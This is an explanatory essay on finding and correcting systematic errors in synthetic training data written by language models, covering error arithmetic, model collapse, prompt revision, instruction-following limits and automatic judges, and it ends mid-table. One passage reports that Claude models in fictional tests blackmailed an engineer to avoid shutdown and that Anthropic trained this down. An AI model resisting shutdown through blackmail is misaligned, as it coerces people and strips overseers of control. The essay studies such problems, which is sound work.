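# Finding and correcting systematic errors in training data written by language models

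## What systematic errors in model-generated training data are

Synthetic training data is text written by one language model (the generator) and used to train another model or the same one (the student). Its low price is a large part of its appeal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgment about which of two answers is better costs a dollar or more, while the same judgment from a strong language model costs less than a cent. The datasets have grown accordingly. Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenThoughts 3, a set of worked reasoning from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens.

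Most of a generator's mistakes reach the student model without anyone having read them. A systematic error is a departure from the specification that recurs in a pattern, so more data from the same source does not cancel it. The specification is the written statement of what the data should contain and what the student should learn from it. Random errors follow no pattern, and correct examples outweigh them.

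### How one item is made

Suppose a developer wants a student that can tell whether an English sentence contains a grammatical mistake. The specification requires sentences on everyday subjects, half of them faulty, each with a verdict and a one-line reason. The developer uses it to write a generation prompt containing instructions, a few worked examples, and variable slots that a program fills for each item, here with "topic: cooking" and "verdict: faulty". The generator returns the sentence "The onions was already brown", the verdict "faulty", and the reason that a plural subject needs "were". A filter then drops the item if it repeats an earlier one or breaks the format. Filters are usually simple rules, sometimes combined with a second language model, called a judge, that scores each item against written criteria. Items that pass go into the training set, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT)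 adjusts the student until it reproduces the verdict and the reason when given the sentence.

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) built an early pipeline of this sort around GPT-3. They wrote 175 tasks by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3 itself, and had it write new ones, then an input and an output for each. They kept a new instruction only if its overlap in wording with every existing one was below a set threshold, and they discarded instructions of unusual length and outputs that merely repeated the input. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions. The pipeline produced a systematic error when GPT-3 wrote the input before the answer. Its sentences for grammar-checking tasks were mostly grammatical, so most examples had the same answer. For tasks with a small set of possible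 answers, the team instead had GPT-3 write the answer first and then an input to match it.

Items like these are instruction-response pairs. Developers also use generators to produce preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Lambert describes how, in Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model reads the prompt, both answers and a principle from a written list, then picks the better answer. Later training pushes the student toward answers like the chosen ones. The choice can be wrong even when both answers are sound. Finally, synthetic documents are standalone texts, such as articles or forum posts, which developers use to teach the student a body of facts rather than a way of answering.

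### Random and systematic error

Suppose a training set has 10,000 items, 200 on each of 50 topics, and 5% of them (500) are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across topics, each topic has 10 wrong items and 190 right ones. The wrong answers will also tend to differ from one another, so no single wrong answer will be common. A student model that gives the most frequent answer will be right on all 50 topics.

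If the same 500 errors are instead concentrated in three topics, the student trains on 47 clean topics, two with no correct examples, and one in which half the examples are wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. Doubling the dataset with the same generator doesn't help, because the two topics that are entirely wrong then hold 400 wrong items each and still no correct ones.

*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors from random ones by cause rather than by pattern. Systematic errors share one cause, so a single fix removes many of them, while random errors have no common cause and patching them one by one does damage elsewhere. The guide puts hallucinations, which a model produces independently of its source text, in a separate category. For training data, it seems more useful to ask whether a hallucination repeats. If a generator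 makes up the same date each time, the model trained on its output learns that date, whereas made-up dates that vary only add noise.

Experiments support the distinction, though less dramatically than the arithmetic might suggest. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random slips. In the other they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. The measure was the share of probability that the trained model gave to the correct solution, against every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced:

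$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%. A model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random slips. Against the consistent false rule it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the comparison covered only solutions of equal length, so it showed no preference for the truth. However, smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions even against random slips, and correct solutions did have an advantage over one differently built false rule. The paper is also a single-author preprint about very small models. Nine points is a slim advantage, so the student's main protection when errors are evenly spread is the 190 correct items per topic, which the wholly wrong topics lack.

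Two further results suggest that systematic errors harm a student model more than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports an experiment on long addition, where researchers can control the errors exactly. Models trained on their own earlier answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. Students can also tolerate a good deal of error that has no single direction. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that a small model trained on worked mathematics gained about as much as it did from human-written solutions, even when a quarter of its examples were deliberately flawed. Its accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose beyond that.

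Errors in model-written data tend to be systematic because thousands of items come from one generator and often one prompt. A few hundred human writers make more mistakes of more kinds, but many of those cancel out. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is "low-noise and high-bias".

### The kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is false content. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes a check of 40 synthetic training answers in which 11 contained a clearly false or fabricated claim. Including doubtful cases, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the count to 16. Both counts are rough because one language model judged the answers and no person checked its verdicts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the standard training objective produces errors even when the training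 text is flawless, often about arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. Such errors become systematic when they repeat, as when the generator gives the same wrong admission score every time a prompt names the same college.

A dataset can also cover too narrow a range even if every item in it is correct. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programming-contest problems and estimated the difficulty of 1,000 of them. None were rated below 1800, and about 90% were rated 2400 to 2600, compared with under a fifth of the problems in a set from real contests. The team wanted hard problems, and their difficulty classifier was only 84% accurate, but they think the narrow range probably contributed to weaker gains on easy problems. Whether this counts as an error depends on the dataset's specification, and it would be a large one if the specification asked for all levels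 of difficulty.

The grammar dataset would have a uniform format or style if every reason opened with "This sentence is incorrect because". The student model would learn that opening along with the grammar, much as a model trained only on questions and answers can overfit to that format.

An accidental link between a surface feature and a label is more damaging. If the generator writes its faulty sentences in a chatty tone and its correct ones in a formal tone, the student can get every training item right by judging tone, and will later mark a grammatical text message as faulty. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns of such spurious patterns when errors pass the filter.

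A training example can be factually correct and still depart from the specified behaviour. *StethoLM* (2026) describes a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, trained on answers that a generator wrote from existing annotations. A clinically trained reviewer sorted the errors by type, and one type was adding plausible clinical interpretations that the annotations did not support. Flattery is another such departure, and Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* that models can learn to side with a user's mistaken view while learning to follow instructions.

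The last kind of error is a trait that no reader could find in the text. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model picks up a preference from the model that generated its training data, even though the data never mention that preference.

### What people find when they check samples

*Self-Instruct* contains an early count of such errors. One of its authors read 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one input and output, and marked whether each part was valid. The audit in *X-Coder* covers 150 randomly chosen training tasks.

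| | Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Wu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | General instructions | Programming-contest tasks |
| Items checked | 200 | 150 |
| Valid or well-defined task | 92% | 90.0% |
| Appropriate input | 79% | not applicable |
| Correct output or solution | 58% | 87.3% |
| Correct expected test outputs | not applicable | 87.3% |

Only 54% of the *Self-Instruct* items were valid in every part, yet fine-tuning GPT-3 on the full set raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that most faulty items were still in the right format or partly right. This explanation is plausible because GPT-3 could barely follow instructions before fine-tuning and had to learn the format first. The result is from 2022, however, and a modern model that already follows instructions has less to gain from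 correctly formatted wrong answers.

The difference between the columns is not a reliable measure of progress, because the tasks differ and Wu and colleagues had already filtered theirs heavily, including discarding about 37% of tasks on which a strong model failed every test. A more important difference is that they looked for causes in their audit. Some tasks asked for a function without saying how a program should read input and print results, and the tests for those tasks expected empty output. This fault caused 94% of the incorrect test outputs, so the team added a rule that rejects the pattern. No single rule would have helped if the same 12.7% error rate had come from nineteen unrelated mistakes.

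The same team found that programs written by one model share some mistakes, so a majority vote among them removes only the mistakes they make independently. They used the majority vote of several model-written programs to determine expected outputs, and tested this method on real contest problems with known answers. The vote was right 89.9% of the time with four programs from one model, and 92.6% of the time with two programs from each of two models.

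Results from other recent checks vary widely. Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina (2025), in *NeMo-Inspector*, report that 47% of the samples in GSM-Plus, a synthetic mathematics set, were of low quality before cleaning. For *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, annotators compared 110 automatic verdicts with their own and found two mistakes. In both, the checker had accepted a wrong answer. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but a checker that errs only by accepting wrong answers would let the same faults through each time.

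### Reuse across generations and model collapse

When a student model generates training data for the next student, it passes its errors on. The extreme outcome is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as the decline of generative models when developers train each new generation on more and more synthetic data. The review identifies three sources of error that accumulate. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, which miss rare cases. Functional expressivity error arises because no model can represent the original distribution exactly. Functional approximation error arises because the training procedure is imperfect.

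Rare cases can disappear from model-generated training data by chance. If one item in 10,000 concerns an unusual subject, a fresh sample of 10,000 items will miss it with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A student model trained on that sample without the subject is unlikely to generate text about it for the next model's training data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that repeated training on synthetic text reduces the variety of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning in language models' output.

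Errors become more common when a step in the loop selects for them. Suppose 2% of items contain a stock phrase, and the judge scores those items slightly higher, so that filtering multiplies the odds that an item contains the phrase by 1.5. After one generation the share is 3%, a change too small to notice. If each student reproduces its training data faithfully and then serves as the next generator, the share is 13% after five generations and more than half after ten. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop of this kind behind a verbal habit in the company's models. False content can persist without such selection, because a student that learned two topics entirely wrong will write them wrong for the next student.

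Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real training. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues for accumulating real and synthetic data together instead of replacing real text with synthetic text. Lambert concludes that real data, varied generators, removal of duplicates and strong quality filters largely prevent collapse. That seems right for wholesale collapse, but these measures seem less likely to catch a particular error in fluent text, because a filter for duplicates will pass the same wrong admission score in fifty different wordings.

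## Writing human feedback into the generation prompt, and where it falls short

Developers usually correct a generator by reading some of its output and editing the generation prompt. They write the specification and a first prompt, generate a small batch, and read a sample for recurring faults. For each recurring fault, they add a rule, an example or a prohibition to the prompt. They repeat the process with a new batch until the remaining faults seem tolerable.

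A first reading of the grammar dataset might yield three notes: almost every faulty sentence has the wrong verb form, every reason opens with "This sentence is incorrect because", and some sentences with the verdict "correct" contain a comma splice (two full sentences with only a comma between them). To widen the range of mistakes, the prompt needs a rule or, better, a new slot for the type of mistake. A prohibition might remove the stock opening. The comma splices probably need a worked example, since the generator evidently doesn't classify them as mistakes. On the second reading, the reviewer has to check whether these faults are gone and whether new ones have replaced them.

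### Two documented pipelines

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced its Claude models' tendency to take harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. One of the datasets consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The specification is Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave.

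A chain of model calls produces each conversation. Claude first reads the constitution and a summary of the unwanted behaviour, then lists the principles relevant to that behaviour. For each principle it proposes types of prompt, and for each type a scenario. From the scenario it writes a user message and a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. The pipeline samples a first response, and Claude reviews the scenario, prompt and response and rewrites the prompt. The pipeline then samples a new response with part of the constitution in the system prompt, and a fresh instance of Claude rewrites that response to fit the constitution better.

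Human feedback enters where Claude rewrites the prompts. The appendix prints a set of notes addressed to Claude, divided into things to fix and things to keep. Many system prompts opened with "You are", which the notes describe as too rigid. Others claimed the model had tools or information it plainly lacked, so the model used its responses to explain that it couldn't do what the prompt said. User messages opened with "Hi there", or the user gave a name, which real users seldom do. The messages were also long, well organised and full of background. The things to keep included the difficult decisions in the user messages and the variety of roles in the system prompts.

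The note about missing tools shows how quickly the correction for one recurring fault grows. Under this note, the writer should define how the model would get the information or, as a fallback, have the user paste it into the message. If the user pastes it, the system prompt shouldn't claim that the model has access to it, since the same prompt would presumably also serve users who pasted nothing. There is an exception for automated messages.

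It is hard to say how well the notes worked. A model trained on a version of the dataset without the prompt-rewriting step had a 2% rate of harmful actions in the tests, within the error bars of the full pipeline's result. Leaving out the rewriting of responses worsened the result far more. However, the tests measure blackmail and sabotage, so they reveal little about whether the users in the training data sound human. The appendix includes one randomly chosen conversation, in which a security architect for a power grid describes the problem in four orderly paragraphs, with percentages and the history of an earlier outage. That message is still longer and tidier than the notes asked for, though a single conversation can't show how common the fault remained.

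The same team generated documents such as blog posts and podcast transcripts to teach the model the constitution's content. The prompts for these documents show signs of corrections made after people read earlier output. A preamble used in every step has an instruction to choose memorable names instead of generic ones "like Chen or Johnson". The drafting prompt repeats this in capital letters and lists seven names to avoid, including Chen, Smith, Sarah and Emily. It also bans dates, author names and links, because the generator would have to invent them. The instructions for the reviewing step include a rule against penalising a document for presenting itself as an Anthropic blog post. That rule was probably added because a reviewer had been too strict, but the post doesn't say.

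The other account is an informal research update on the Alignment Forum from Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team. The team wanted to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits, which it specified in a "traits document" that began as a short list of bullet points. For each trait, a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented a scenario where the trait would matter and turned it into a user prompt. A critique step checked that the scenario was realistic and called for the trait. Showing the critic how the model answered with no special instructions helped, because an answer full of platitudes meant the prompt needed details that would force closer engagement. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered the prompt with the trait in its system prompt, and refined the answer in a separate conversation. An automatic filter removed unrealistic items and near-duplicates.

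For a trait called "appropriate agency", the team generated examples in which the user's question left something out and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team's explanation is that if every example in a dataset calls for a behaviour, the model learns to do it always, because the data contains no examples of holding back.

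The team looked for patterns across many items, with a language model's help, and then listed patterns to avoid, which they call anti-patterns, in the prompts for generation and rewriting. One is the "conversion arc", in which a character frustrated with Gemini has an epiphany about its true intentions. Another is "propaganda", or corporate praise of the model with little substance. They also changed the specification. The traits document that worked best explained how to trade traits off against one another and when not to follow them. The team ran no comprehensive experiments to separate the effects of these changes. They guess that other generators will need other anti-patterns, in which case one team's list may be of limited use to a team using a different model.

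### A tool that collects the comments

*Promptomatix* (Murthy, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) implements part of this cycle in software. The tool, built at Salesforce, starts from a task description in plain English, generates synthetic examples of the task, and uses them to tune a prompt. Feedback would be handled the same way if the examples were used to train a student instead. Users can mark a synthetic example as unrepresentative, suggest a change, or add an example of a missing case. They can also comment on a highlighted passage of the tuned prompt, and the tool stores the comment with its exact position.

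If the feedback shows that another round is needed, the tool incorporates the comments into the task description, generates new examples from the revised description, and tunes the prompt again. A comment on one example, such as "real customers rarely mention their order number" beside a synthetic complaint, therefore changes the instructions for all later examples.

That is convenient, but it also spreads mistakes. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the tool gives every comment equal weight, whatever the commenter's expertise, and can't resolve conflicting comments. The algorithm also draws its training and validation examples from the same synthetic set. A mistaken comment would change the validation examples along with the prompt, so the score could go up anyway. The published benchmark results compare the whole tool with other methods, so they don't show how much the users' comments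 contributed.

### What the practice does well

At a minute per item, reading 50 items takes less than an hour, and no model has to be trained to find the fault. Google DeepMind's team makes this argument for inspecting data in general, saying that it takes less effort to find a pattern in the data than to discover it later in the trained model's behaviour.

A correction written into the prompt is also easier to inspect than one made by further training, which leaves no comparable text to read. The ban on "Chen" is a line of English that a colleague can read, question and delete. If a later batch turns out badly, the developer can compare two versions of the prompt and see what changed.

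I think the main advantage of human feedback is that a reader catches faults nobody had specified, which a fully automatic check against a fixed list would miss. Nobody would have specified in advance that users shouldn't give their names, or that characters shouldn't have epiphanies about Gemini. A person writes these rules only after noticing something odd in the text.

### How many items a reader needs

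A fault that affects a share *p* of all items will appear at least once in a random sample of *n* items with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of items with the fault | 10 items read | 50 items read | 300 items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The first round of reading feels productive because common faults show up almost at once, but rarer faults take many more items to find. If a fault affects 1% of items, a reader has only a 40% chance of seeing it in a sample of 50 and needs about 300 items for a 95% chance. If it affects one item in a thousand, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 items, though the fault would still affect a thousand items in a dataset of a million.

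These figures are optimistic because they count a single sighting as a discovery. The cycle depends on noticing that a fault recurs, so the reader has to see it at least twice. With a 1% fault, the chance of that is 9% in 50 items and 80% in 300. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. A reader who recognises it half the time has a 78% chance of catching it at least once in 300 items, compared with 95% for a reader who always does.

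Concentrated errors are even harder to recognise. Suppose one topic out of 50 is entirely wrong and makes up 2% of the data. A random sample of 50 items will contain at most one item from that topic nearly three quarters of the time. The reader may well see one wrong answer, but it will look like an isolated mistake. Sampling evenly across topics guarantees an item from each, and taking several per topic would show the pattern, but the reader would have to read a few hundred items.

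Reading a second sample after changing the prompt has the same weakness. If the edit did nothing and the fault still affects 1% of items, a new sample of 50 will contain no examples of it 60% of the time, and the developer will conclude that the new rule worked.

The arithmetic doesn't apply to a fault like the constant requests for clarification, because no single item was faulty. A larger sample would have helped only if the reader had counted how often the model asked and had known roughly how often it should.

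### Adding rules to a long prompt

Each round of human feedback tends to lengthen the prompt. By a rough count, the preamble and drafting prompt for Anthropic's synthetic documents contain nearly twenty requirements. If a generator followed each of twenty rules 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would follow all twenty in 36% of items.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words, each a separate instruction. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of the words, and models tended to favour earlier instructions. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), some reasoning models were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly, while other models declined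 steadily or dropped off early. The preference for early instructions was strongest at 150 to 200 instructions. It was slight in short lists and faded in very long ones, where models missed instructions throughout.

Those limits are out of date for this task. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post from a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reports a May 2026 rerun of the test. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip.

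Including a word is an easy instruction, though, and it rarely gets in the way of another. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined 36 types of rule, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs, or keeping every word within a certain length. A program checked each one. Averaged over 15 models, the chance of following any one rule when there were *k* of them was close to

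$$0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models dropped below half at three or fewer. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the problem couldn't be fixed by removing a pair of rules that conflicted. Asking the model to plan first didn't help. Letting it correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed it to handle only one or two more rules.

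GPT-5.5 can manage 5,000 required words but not seven rules, partly because of how the tests are scored. A report with 99% of the 5,000 words is missing 50 of them, and would fail if every instruction had to be met. The rest of the difference comes from the kind of rule. In Vasileva's test, with each added rule, rules about structure lost twice as large a share of their starting success rate as rules about wording did. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint, also mixed types of rule, and tested five models on lists of 10 to 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced a single fully compliant response, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt.

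The share of fully compliant items is perhaps too strict a measure for training data, since an item that breaks one rule in twenty may still be good. The rules to worry about are those the generator breaks repeatedly, and the tests suggest that these will often concern structure, such as length or the order of parts. New feedback usually goes at the end of the prompt. That would be a bad place for it in a list of 150 rules, but most generation prompts are probably closer in length to those in Vasileva's test of up to 12 rules, where position made almost no difference.

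A developer who checks compliance with a judge model may miss the problem. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model passed 65.7% of responses and a program passed only 21.3%. But he also cites one in which repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

*AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on long instructions for AI agents, with about 12 requirements in 1,700 words. It recommends splitting the task into steps with shorter instructions. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind pipelines both do this by using separate calls to write the scenario, the prompt and the answer, so no single call has to follow both a rule about how users talk and a rule about the assistant's reasoning.

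### Variety across separate calls

Some feedback concerns the dataset as a whole, such as a complaint that too many users give their names or that too many sentences are about cooking. A person writing a hundred messages can keep count, but a generator usually writes each item in a separate call and can't see the others. If the prompt says "vary the topic", every call gets the same instruction, and many calls will produce the same topic.

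*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known study of how alike such answers are. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reports that the results formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. It also found that different models gave very similar answers, which suggests that mixing generators adds less variety than one might hope.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original study's responses, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. So the answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics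 they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the original study's baseline. The study measured similarity by turning each response into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, and it treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which score around 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody has measured how much people's answers to the same prompts would vary, and people have long used the river as a metaphor.

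That gap matters a lot for claims about human creativity, but less for someone building a dataset. If the specification requires varied metaphors, a set in which four out of five are about rivers doesn't meet it, regardless of what people would have written.

The more reliable remedy is to decide the variety outside the individual call. Slots in the prompt can be filled with a different topic or name each time, in whatever proportions the specification requires. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document and split them into several thousand subtypes before writing any documents. They also had it write several documents within one context, where it could see the earlier ones. Both steps make the documents more varied, but the list of types still comes from a model, and any type it omits will be missing from the whole dataset.

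### Changing standards while reading

The reader is a source of inconsistency too. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool in which people grade a model's outputs to help choose automatic checks. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their idea of what the criteria should be, an effect they call criteria drift. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen.

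In the grammar dataset, a reader might accept the first thirty reasons and then notice that none of them would help a learner. The reader then starts counting reasons like "needs a subject-verb agreement" as faults, so the tally for the batch mixes two standards. If the next batch has more faults by the new standard, the prompt may have got worse, or the reader may just have become stricter. Regrading some of the old batch alongside the new one, without knowing which is which, would distinguish these explanations, but it adds to the reading.

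Criteria drift is partly a reason to write feedback into the generation prompt, because no one can write the full specification before seeing outputs. But if the new standard goes only into the prompt, the prompt and the specification describe different datasets. A judge or second reader who works from the specification will then pass items that the first reader would reject. Google DeepMind's team avoided some of this by revising the traits document itself.

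### What replaces a prohibited pattern

A ban removes one pattern without specifying what should replace it. Suppose a generator calls 30% of its characters Chen, 20% Sarah and 15% Elena, and spreads the rest over many names. If banning Chen and Sarah leaves the other names in the same proportions to one another, Elena's share rises to 15/50, or 30%, which makes the name as overused as Chen was.

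The metaphor experiment comes closest to testing this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that told the model to avoid clichés, or to think of the metaphor most models would produce and choose a different one. Under the strongest of these prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The wording became much more varied, but twice as many responses were impossible to classify, so the count of ideas is uncertain. Some single idea still accounted for about a third of the classifiable responses, which is consistent with the worry about substitutes but does not prove it.

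Anthropic's data may contain a small instance of one habit replacing another. The notes included a complaint about system prompts that open with "You are", and the randomly chosen conversation has one that opens with "As an AI assistant with expertise in cybersecurity". One example isn't enough to show whether that phrase became a habit too.

Murthy and colleagues advise writing instructions as "do" rather than "don't" because, they say, models sometimes ignore or reverse a negative. They report no experiment on this, and in one that Kutomanov reviews, models complied with prohibitions almost as well when they had a second task to do at the same time. The better reason to prefer a positive instruction is that it specifies the replacement. "Open with the word that is wrong" leaves less to the generator's habits than "don't open with 'This sentence is incorrect because'", although it will also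 produce uniform openings unless a slot in the prompt varies them.

A developer can easily miss a substitute phrase when reading the new batch. A search for "This sentence is incorrect because" will find nothing, even if every reason now begins with "The error here is".

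## Checking examples one at a time

A person can read only a few hundred items, but an automatic check can examine every item in the dataset. If a fault affects 1% of a million items, a check that detects it will find all ten thousand. The most reliable checks run code or compare an answer with a correct one from another source. The least reliable use other language models, which may have the same faults as the generator.

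### Running code and comparing with known answers

If an item contains a program, the developer can compile it and run it against tests. If it contains a mathematical answer and the correct answer is available, a few lines of code can compare the two.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* how much good data such a check can recover from a poor generator. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which ordinary software can calculate exactly. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. But the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the model couldn't pick out its own good answers.

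For the grammar dataset, the correct verdicts are known if a program introduces the mistakes. If it changes "were" to "was" in a correct sentence, for example, the verdict "faulty" is certain. But a program can make only the mistakes somebody has coded.

These checks can also miss errors in whatever they don't test. Bad reasoning can pass if it reaches the correct final answer, and a wrong program can pass if the tests are incomplete. Tests are even less reliable when models supply the expected outputs, as in *X-Coder*.

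### Format and consistency rules

Other rules don't need a correct answer to compare against. Some check length, required fields, permitted labels, banned phrases and duplicates. Others check whether the parts of an item agree, such as whether the verdict matches the one given in the prompt's slot. Developers can write such rules for almost any dataset, and the rules give the same result every time.

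*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) reports how often generated data needed such rules. Open-weight models wrote sentences with grammatical annotations. When they had to give each word a category such as noun or verb, about 1.6% of the words had a label outside the permitted set. Structural repairs were much more common, at about 28%, when the models had to link the words of a sentence into a tree. Because of duplicates and low variety, the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as they needed for these two tasks.

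After the repairs, every tree was valid, but a parser trained on trees from Gemma 3 12B scored 24.9% on real sentences, compared with 93.2% for one trained on human annotations. The rules ensured that the links formed a tree, but not that they joined the right words.

### Turning past prompt edits into checks

A judge model can check things that no simple rule covers, such as whether a reason would help a learner. It needs written criteria, and many of these are already in the generation prompt's revision history, because people usually add a rule after noticing a fault.

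*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that extracts criteria from this history by comparing each version of a prompt with the one before. For each change, GPT-4 lists criteria that a good output should meet, then writes a Python function to test each one. Some functions are plain code, such as a word count. Others ask a language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response is concise. For the grammar dataset, the ban on "This sentence is incorrect because" would become a text search, and the rule about comma splices would probably become a question for a language model.

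A few edits can produce more than 50 candidate checks, and many are redundant or wrong. In an early version, GPT-4 turned the criterion "avoid unrelated ideas" into a search for phrases containing the word "unrelated". Applying all the candidates rejected every good output. SPADE therefore uses about 75 outputs per pipeline, each labelled good or bad, to choose which checks to keep. It looks for a small set that together catches at least 60% of the bad outputs and rejects at most 25% of the good ones.

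SPADE has to apply the 25% limit on rejected good outputs to the whole set of checks, because small error rates add up. In a pipeline that suggests outfits, 67 checks each met the limit, but together they rejected 88% of the good outputs.

With so few labelled outputs, some faults will have no example, so a useful check for one of them would look worthless. SPADE therefore asks GPT-4 which checks make others redundant, and tries to drop a check only if a selected check makes it redundant. Averaged over nine pipelines, this version wrongly rejected about 10% of good outputs, compared with about 32% when keeping every check that individually met the limit. However, it caught 93% of bad outputs, down from nearly 100%.

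These figures come from the same labelled outputs that SPADE used to choose the checks, so they would probably be worse on new data. SPADE also depends on what people have already noticed, so it can miss whatever replaces a banned phrase.

### What a judge leaves behind

Suppose 15% of items have fault A, 5% have fault B, and 80% are good. A judge rejects 80% of the items with fault A, 10% of those with fault B, and 10% of the good items.

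| | Share before | Rejected | Left from 100 items | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 15% | 80% | 3.0 | 3.8% |
| Fault B | 5% | 10% | 4.5 | 5.7% |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 72.0 | 90.6% |

After filtering, each kind's share is the number of items of that kind left divided by the total left, which is 79.5 here. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for the share of the remaining data that is real after an imperfect detector tries to remove generated data.

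The filter cuts bad items from 20% to 9.4% of the data, but fault B rises from 5% to 5.7%. The judge rejects B items exactly as often as good ones, so there is still one B item for every 16 good ones, and B's share grows because the judge rejects A items more often. Making the judge stricter about A would raise B's share further, to 5.9% if it rejected every A item. Generating more data and filtering it the same way would leave the shares unchanged.

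The generator in the grammar example doesn't treat comma splices as mistakes. If the judge shares this blind spot, it will accept a comma splice labelled "correct" as readily as a properly labelled sentence. Its scores won't reveal these errors, so people need to label some examples to estimate the true error rate.

### Agreement among several models

One response is to use several judges, keep only the items that most of them accept, and send the rest to a person. When the judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful sign of error. Their agreement is good evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes.

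Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' mistakes coincide. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the team compared its choices with reference labels. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5. The best models shared more of their errors, as results on 400 pairs from the RewardBench test show:

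| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
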